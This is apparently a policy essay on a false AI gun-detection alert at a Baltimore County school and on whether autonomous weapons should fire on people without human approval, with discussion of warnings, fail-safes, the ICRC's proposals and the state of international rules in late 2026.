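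The inspector general recommended three further changes. The safety office should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system should train senior staff and the police on the procedure twice a year. Officials had told the investigators that school administrators received training before the system went live, but they could not produce attendance records. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

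The app and a shorter list of recipients address the causes of the missed message. Retraining is a weaker remedy because it depends on a principal remembering the procedure months later while looking at what seems to be a student with a gun. None of these changes would stop false alerts. Later in 2025, another false alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, where they searched and found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025).

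On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. They are seeking damages and an order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. In their complaint, they accuse the schools of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That is an overstatement, since the schools had a review procedure and it identified the mistake within two minutes. Their criticism of what happened to the review's result is better supported.

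Omnilert apologised the next day, saying what the students went through "should not have happened". It defended its practice of sending anything that might be a gun to human reviewers, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026)). That practice is sensible when a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes to dismiss, but much harder to defend when one can end with police officers pointing guns at teenagers. The case for a sensitive detector therefore depends on how reliably cancelling an alert stops the police response.

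The Lawyers' Committee, which represents the students, proposes that the system automatically log each cancellation in the police dispatch software. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and tell officers when a call came from an AI alert. The designated reviewers would also have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation. The dispatch check would probably have worked at Kenwood even though the principal missed the text, if the resource officer told the dispatcher that the report came from Omnilert.

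## Should an autonomous guard be allowed to move from warning to force?

A machine can already detect a person, challenge him through a loudspeaker and track what he does next. Roboticists, military analysts, humanitarian lawyers and governments disagree about whether it should be allowed to shoot him without human approval. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on such weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

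### A guard with no life to protect

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure about a stranger has to weigh his own life against the stranger's. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure, move closer for a better look, or let an attacker shoot first. Arkin adds that robots feel no fear or anger and need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, the error that Navy specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes. He proposed software called an "ethical governor", which would block a shot unless the rules of engagement called for it and no law forbade it. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow jobs, such as guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. In 2018 the US government likewise told the Geneva talks that unmanned machines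 could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence.

At a checkpoint, this would change the calculation a good deal. Firing saves lives on average only if:

chance of an attack > *h* ÷ (*h* + *L*)

Here *L* is the number of people a successful attacker would kill, and *h* is the number who die if the guard fires on a harmless car. With five soldiers at the barrier and only a driver in the car, the threshold is one in six, as in the Iraqi example. If a robot guards the barrier alone and the bomb has a one-in-ten chance of killing a passer-by, *L* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. If the bomb would destroy only the robot, no level of suspicion would justify killing the driver.

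A robot could also check things that soldiers could not check safely. When American troops killed Ali Salem Gaber in his parked lorry, he was probably too far away to hear a shout. A robot moving at a slow jog could have reached the lorry in little more than a minute and knocked on the door.

But guards usually protect other people. A robotic gun at the gate of an air base has no life to lose, but the people asleep behind it could be killed, so *L* has to include them. The robot's ability to wait helps only if it stands far enough in front of them. A robot 150 metres ahead of the soldiers gives them nine more seconds to judge a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour.

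The patience that Arkin describes is a setting that someone can change. Commanders may not want a robot that never defends itself, because people who learn that it won't fire can wreck or steal it. If a commander had the robot designated as protected property under the US standing rules, the robot would have itself to protect.

Most of these advantages come from the robot being expendable, and an unarmed robot is just as expendable. It could drive up to the lorry or stand in the road with a stop sign while soldiers watched from a safe distance. Arkin's argument therefore strongly supports sending a machine forward to warn and look, but gives much weaker support to letting it decide to fire. Arming the robot helps only when an attack comes too fast for anyone to approve a shot.

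### Safeguards before the trigger

In a 2018 CNA paper, Larry Lewis started with the mistakes people make. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons for four years, and Lewis objected that many of them were treating their main safeguard, having a person make the final decision to fire, as a "panacea". An observer at a 2017 meeting had worried that a machine would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis called the implied faith in human soldiers unfounded and cited several cases in Afghanistan.

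Lewis wanted the diplomats to concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks, whether people or machines made them. Human control would then cover the whole process of choosing targets, including planning, testing and deciding where to use the weapon. Armies would start with the easiest settings and move to harder ones only after learning from experience. He also wanted governments to compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons made fewer of these mistakes, he suggested, using them might count as one of the "feasible precautions" that the law of war requires of attackers.

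In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He wants the Pentagon to certify the people who plan these missions and to limit the weapons to certain types of target and situation. He also warns against keeping launch authority at needlessly high levels of command.

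The Afghan record supports Lewis on the value of planning, but it does not show that the person at the trigger is useless. If an operator catches only half of a machine's mistakes, removing him doubles the number of people it wrongly shoots. How many he catches depends on what he can see and how long he has. The reviewers at Kenwood High School had an image and were not under attack, and they cancelled the false alert within two minutes. The tactical director who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 had seconds and had not examined the track. The operator of a sentry gun watching a man on foot usually has minutes.

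Planning also helps little with people nobody expected. After a month of watching a fence, a commander knows the shepherd who passes every morning but nothing about a lost driver who walks up at three in the morning. A program that compares people with the usual pattern will rate the driver as suspicious because he is new, however good its data on the shepherd.

Easy settings also need to be chosen carefully, because a guard can misidentify civilians even when it has the information to identify them. Lewis gives air defence as an example of a setting where civilians are rarely present or are easy to identify, but the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while it was flying in a marked airway with a civil transponder code.

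His most useful comparison is with self-driving cars. He cites a study in which they were five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not allow for people breaking them. The figure comes from early test cars and is a poor guide to current ones, but an autonomous guard could fail in the same way. Army investigators found that soldiers had kept to the rules in most of the Iraqi shootings they examined, and a machine that followed its protocol perfectly could still kill drivers like those.

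### Judging what a person means to do

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people and ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its user cannot predict. An ICRC official stressed in August 2026 that the organization is not seeking to ban every autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor (2026)). Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC would allow this to continue within limits.

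The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether soldiers may lawfully attack someone depends on that person's status, conduct and intent, all of which can change within seconds. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know who will trigger it, or exactly when and where, so he has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. This is feasible for a warship, because its status does not change from one hour to the next, but the ICRC thinks it is difficult or impossible when the targets are people.

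Surrender shows the problem best. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded man may gesture incoherently, or crawl towards the enemy to get treatment. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among those that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk. An engineer can't program the response until someone settles that disagreement. The disagreement also fits a wider finding by the UN's disarmament research institute that many disputes about how the law applies to autonomous weapons are older disputes about the law itself (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*).

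Human Rights Watch made a related argument in 2012, using the example of a mother who runs after her children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and understand what she is doing, but a machine might detect only two armed figures and a third running towards it.

People also get this wrong. The sniper in Shuja'iyya made the kind of contextual judgement that the ICRC wants to preserve, and it led him to shoot two hostages who had a white flag. But his battalion commander responded to a shout in Hebrew, a clue that nobody had planned for, by repeating his order to hold fire. His response is a better argument for human judgement than any general claim that people are reliable.

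The ICRC uses legal reasoning and hypothetical cases to argue that only humans can reliably assess context. The machine it describes compares sensor readings with a general profile, such as a shape or a heat signature. That description fits existing sentry guns well, but current AI models can describe what people in a picture are doing, so the technical part of the argument may weaken. Researchers could test this part by filming volunteers surrendering at different distances and in different ways, some limping or carrying a child, and others pretending to surrender before an attack. They could then compare the software's answers with those of trained operators who had watched the same footage. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) proposes that some safeguards, including recognition of surrender, may be a way of complying with existing law rather than an optional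 feature. If so, armies would need such results before fielding the weapon.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric call the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026)). People who hold this view would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

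If the main concern is mistakes, the guard could require both the machine and the operator to conclude that someone is attacking before it fires. Suppose each misses one surrender in ten and their errors are independent. Together they would wrongly shoot only one surrendering person in 100. But if each also mistakes one attacker in ten for a harmless person, they would spare 19 attackers in 100. To keep the judgements independent, the operator should record his own view of the image before the machine displays its label.

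On the evidence so far, a machine should be allowed to run all harmless warning steps by itself, and a person should approve any shot at a human being. The case for an exception is strongest when the target is a missile or another object that arrives too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, and weakest when it is one person walking towards a fence.

### Design choices and their costs

The most important setting is what the gun does when its operator doesn't answer. In the earlier example, 120 workers and one attacker enter the base's guarded strip over ten years. If the link to the operator were down 1 per cent of the time, a gun that fired whenever it lost contact would shoot about one worker in that period. A gun that held fire would fail to shoot the attacker only one time in 100, or every time if he could jam the link. Holding fire is therefore the right default, but the base needs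 another way to stop an attacker who can jam signals.

A fence or a ditch is the best candidate. It takes the same time to cross whether or not the link is working, and it keeps out people who cannot hear or see a warning. It also helps show whether an approach is deliberate, because someone can miss a loudspeaker warning but can hardly climb a three-metre fence by accident. A defector or a frightened refugee might still climb it on purpose. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use barriers to keep civilians out of areas where autonomous weapons are active. However, barriers slow ordinary traffic, create queues that attackers can target, and cannot easily follow a patrol or a moving front line.

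Barriers also help answer the objection that attackers will study a predictable protocol. If a gun never fires at anyone more than 50 metres away, an attacker can safely prepare at 51, or send a child ahead to find out where the warnings start. But harmless people need the protocol to be predictable, because they can obey a rule only if they know it. Nineteenth-century cryptographers faced a similar problem and concluded that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. A guard's operators could likewise publish the warnings and the boundary, and rely on walls and distance that work even when attackers know the rules. They could still keep the soldiers' response time secret.

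A loudspeaker and a light work best together if people who miss one are no more likely than anyone else to miss the other. Designers could check this by testing both signals on volunteers in fog, in wind and with ear protectors on. A single controller fault could also silence the loudspeaker and switch off the light while the software records that it has given two warnings. A microphone and a light sensor on the turret would let the system confirm that the signals had gone out, and the software should not count a warning without that confirmation. Adding channels also makes it more likely that warnings will contradict each other, for example if the light means "stop" and the voice orders the person to go back.

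The harder problem is telling whether a person noticed the warning. A camera might detect a turned head, a change of pace or brake lights. In the earlier Iraqi illustration, about 50 harmless drivers failed to stop for every attacker. Suppose nine in ten of those harmless drivers never noticed the signal, and the guard can tell. Among drivers who noticed and kept coming, there would be about five harmless people for each attacker, so the chance that a driver is an attacker rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. Attackers would then learn to act as if they hadn't noticed. The guard can use a visible reaction as evidence that the warning was noticed, but if it sees none, it should try another signal or close a barrier rather than assume the person is refusing to stop.

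Non-lethal steps gain time, but they can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If the gun fired a sponge-tipped round at everyone who did not answer, and 5 per cent of the 120 workers missed the challenge, it would hit six workers in ten years. That is much better than killing them, but some could lose an eye. A non-lethal step can also make it harder to obey. A dazzled driver may not see where to stop, and tear gas can make a person run in any direction. Steps that leave people able to see, hear and turn back put the fewest at risk, so a machine should use those first and leave anything that can injure to an operator.

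An order to stop has to reach every gun and soldier covering the same ground. In Shuja'iyya, two soldiers beside a tank did not receive it. Engineers can design autonomous guns to require repeated permission to fire instead of an order to stop. The command post would send each gun a signal every ten seconds, and any gun that did not receive one would lock itself. A person walking at an ordinary pace would cover only about 14 metres before the gun locked. But one jammer could disable every gun. Soldiers nearby would also need a way to receive the order to stop, because locking the guns would not stop them from firing their rifles.

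Finally, the guard should record every encounter, including those that ended harmlessly. Lewis's comparison of error rates requires these records. By the rule of thumb used for McChrystal's figures, showing that a gun would fire on fewer than 5 per cent of harmless people takes about 60 encounters without such an error. A base with 12 encounters a year would need five years to show this, and 25 years to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Bases could pool their records, and could run new software with the gun disconnected for the first few years, logging what it would have done. Deveraux suggests a database for reporting mishaps, modelled on aviation safety. It would be more useful if it also included near misses, since almost firing on a farmer reveals the same fault as firing on one. The main drawbacks are the staff time needed to review the footage and the risk that an enemy steals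 the records and learns where the system is weak.

### What the rules require about warnings

None of the main rules or proposals on autonomous weapons requires a machine to warn a person before it fires, though two older documents on other subjects come closer to requiring this.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Human role | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | No specific duty; the rules of engagement apply |
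| ICRC's proposed treaty clauses | Proposal | Autonomous weapons may not target people | None proposed |
| UN expert group's draft of December 2025 | A stage in the talks | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No specific duty; the general rules on precautions apply |
| Geneva decision of November 2026 | Two years of drafting ahead | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mine protocol, as amended in 1996 | Binding on states that have joined it | Troops monitor certain minefields | Marking and fencing, and advance warning if circumstances permit |
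| UN principles on police firearms, 1990 | Not binding | The officer decides | A clear warning with time to observe it, with exceptions |

According to Deveraux, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and made minor revisions in 2017 and 2023. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated November, still uses the 2023 text as the American definition. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. Supervised weapons that defend a manned base are exempt only if they target objects such as missiles, so a gun that selected people as targets would need approval.

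One provision of the directive comes close to making holding fire the default. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. But a commander could set limits that allowed fire at anyone who ignored two warnings, and the gun would then be working as intended. Deveraux finds that the directive covers development thoroughly but gives little guidance on when and how to use the weapons. Nobody has spelled out what the standing rules' instruction to warn "when time and circumstances permit" means for a machine that has plenty of time and is in no danger itself.

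The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two clauses that would rule out an autonomous checkpoint gun. One would forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, which covers anyone on foot. The other would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, which excludes ordinary cars. The clauses would still allow remote-controlled guns and machines that only give warnings. They would not improve the warnings that come before a soldier decides to shoot, which failed in most of the checkpoint cases. The ICRC also worries that police would adopt autonomous guns, although human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort.

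The governments' own text is looser. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the UN's expert group on these weapons, calls for limits on where and how long they operate, timely deactivation, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. It also requires governments to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. This would leave out near misses, and probably many mistakes like the Calipari shooting, which the Army found to be within the rules of engagement. The text mentions neither surrender nor warning a person who approaches. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, including advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, but the warning rule usually means telling residents to leave before a strike and was not written for a guard deciding whether a particular stranger is hostile.

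The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a UN transcript. Lundgren and Wood quote its definition, which covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They think this is too broad, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. But a sentry gun manufacturer could argue that a turret with only tear gas and sponge rounds falls outside the definition, so it may be too narrow for these weapons.

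Governments also disagree about how much human control their agreed report requires. In a statement recorded by the UN, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an officer who switches on a sentry gun at dusk and sleeps while it operates might have exercised enough control. The ICRC would reject that reading for a gun aimed at people.

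On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus and that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

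The drafters could take a rule on warnings from the same convention. Its amended mine protocol requires forces that lay certain anti-personnel mines to mark, fence and watch the area to keep civilians out. The ICRC already classes mines as simple autonomous weapons, and a gun that fires at whoever crosses a line poses much the same danger to a lost farmer. The police principles would also require that people have time to notice a warning. They let an officer skip the warning if giving it would put him at undue risk. That exception could not apply to risk to a machine, but it could still apply to danger to the people the machine guards.
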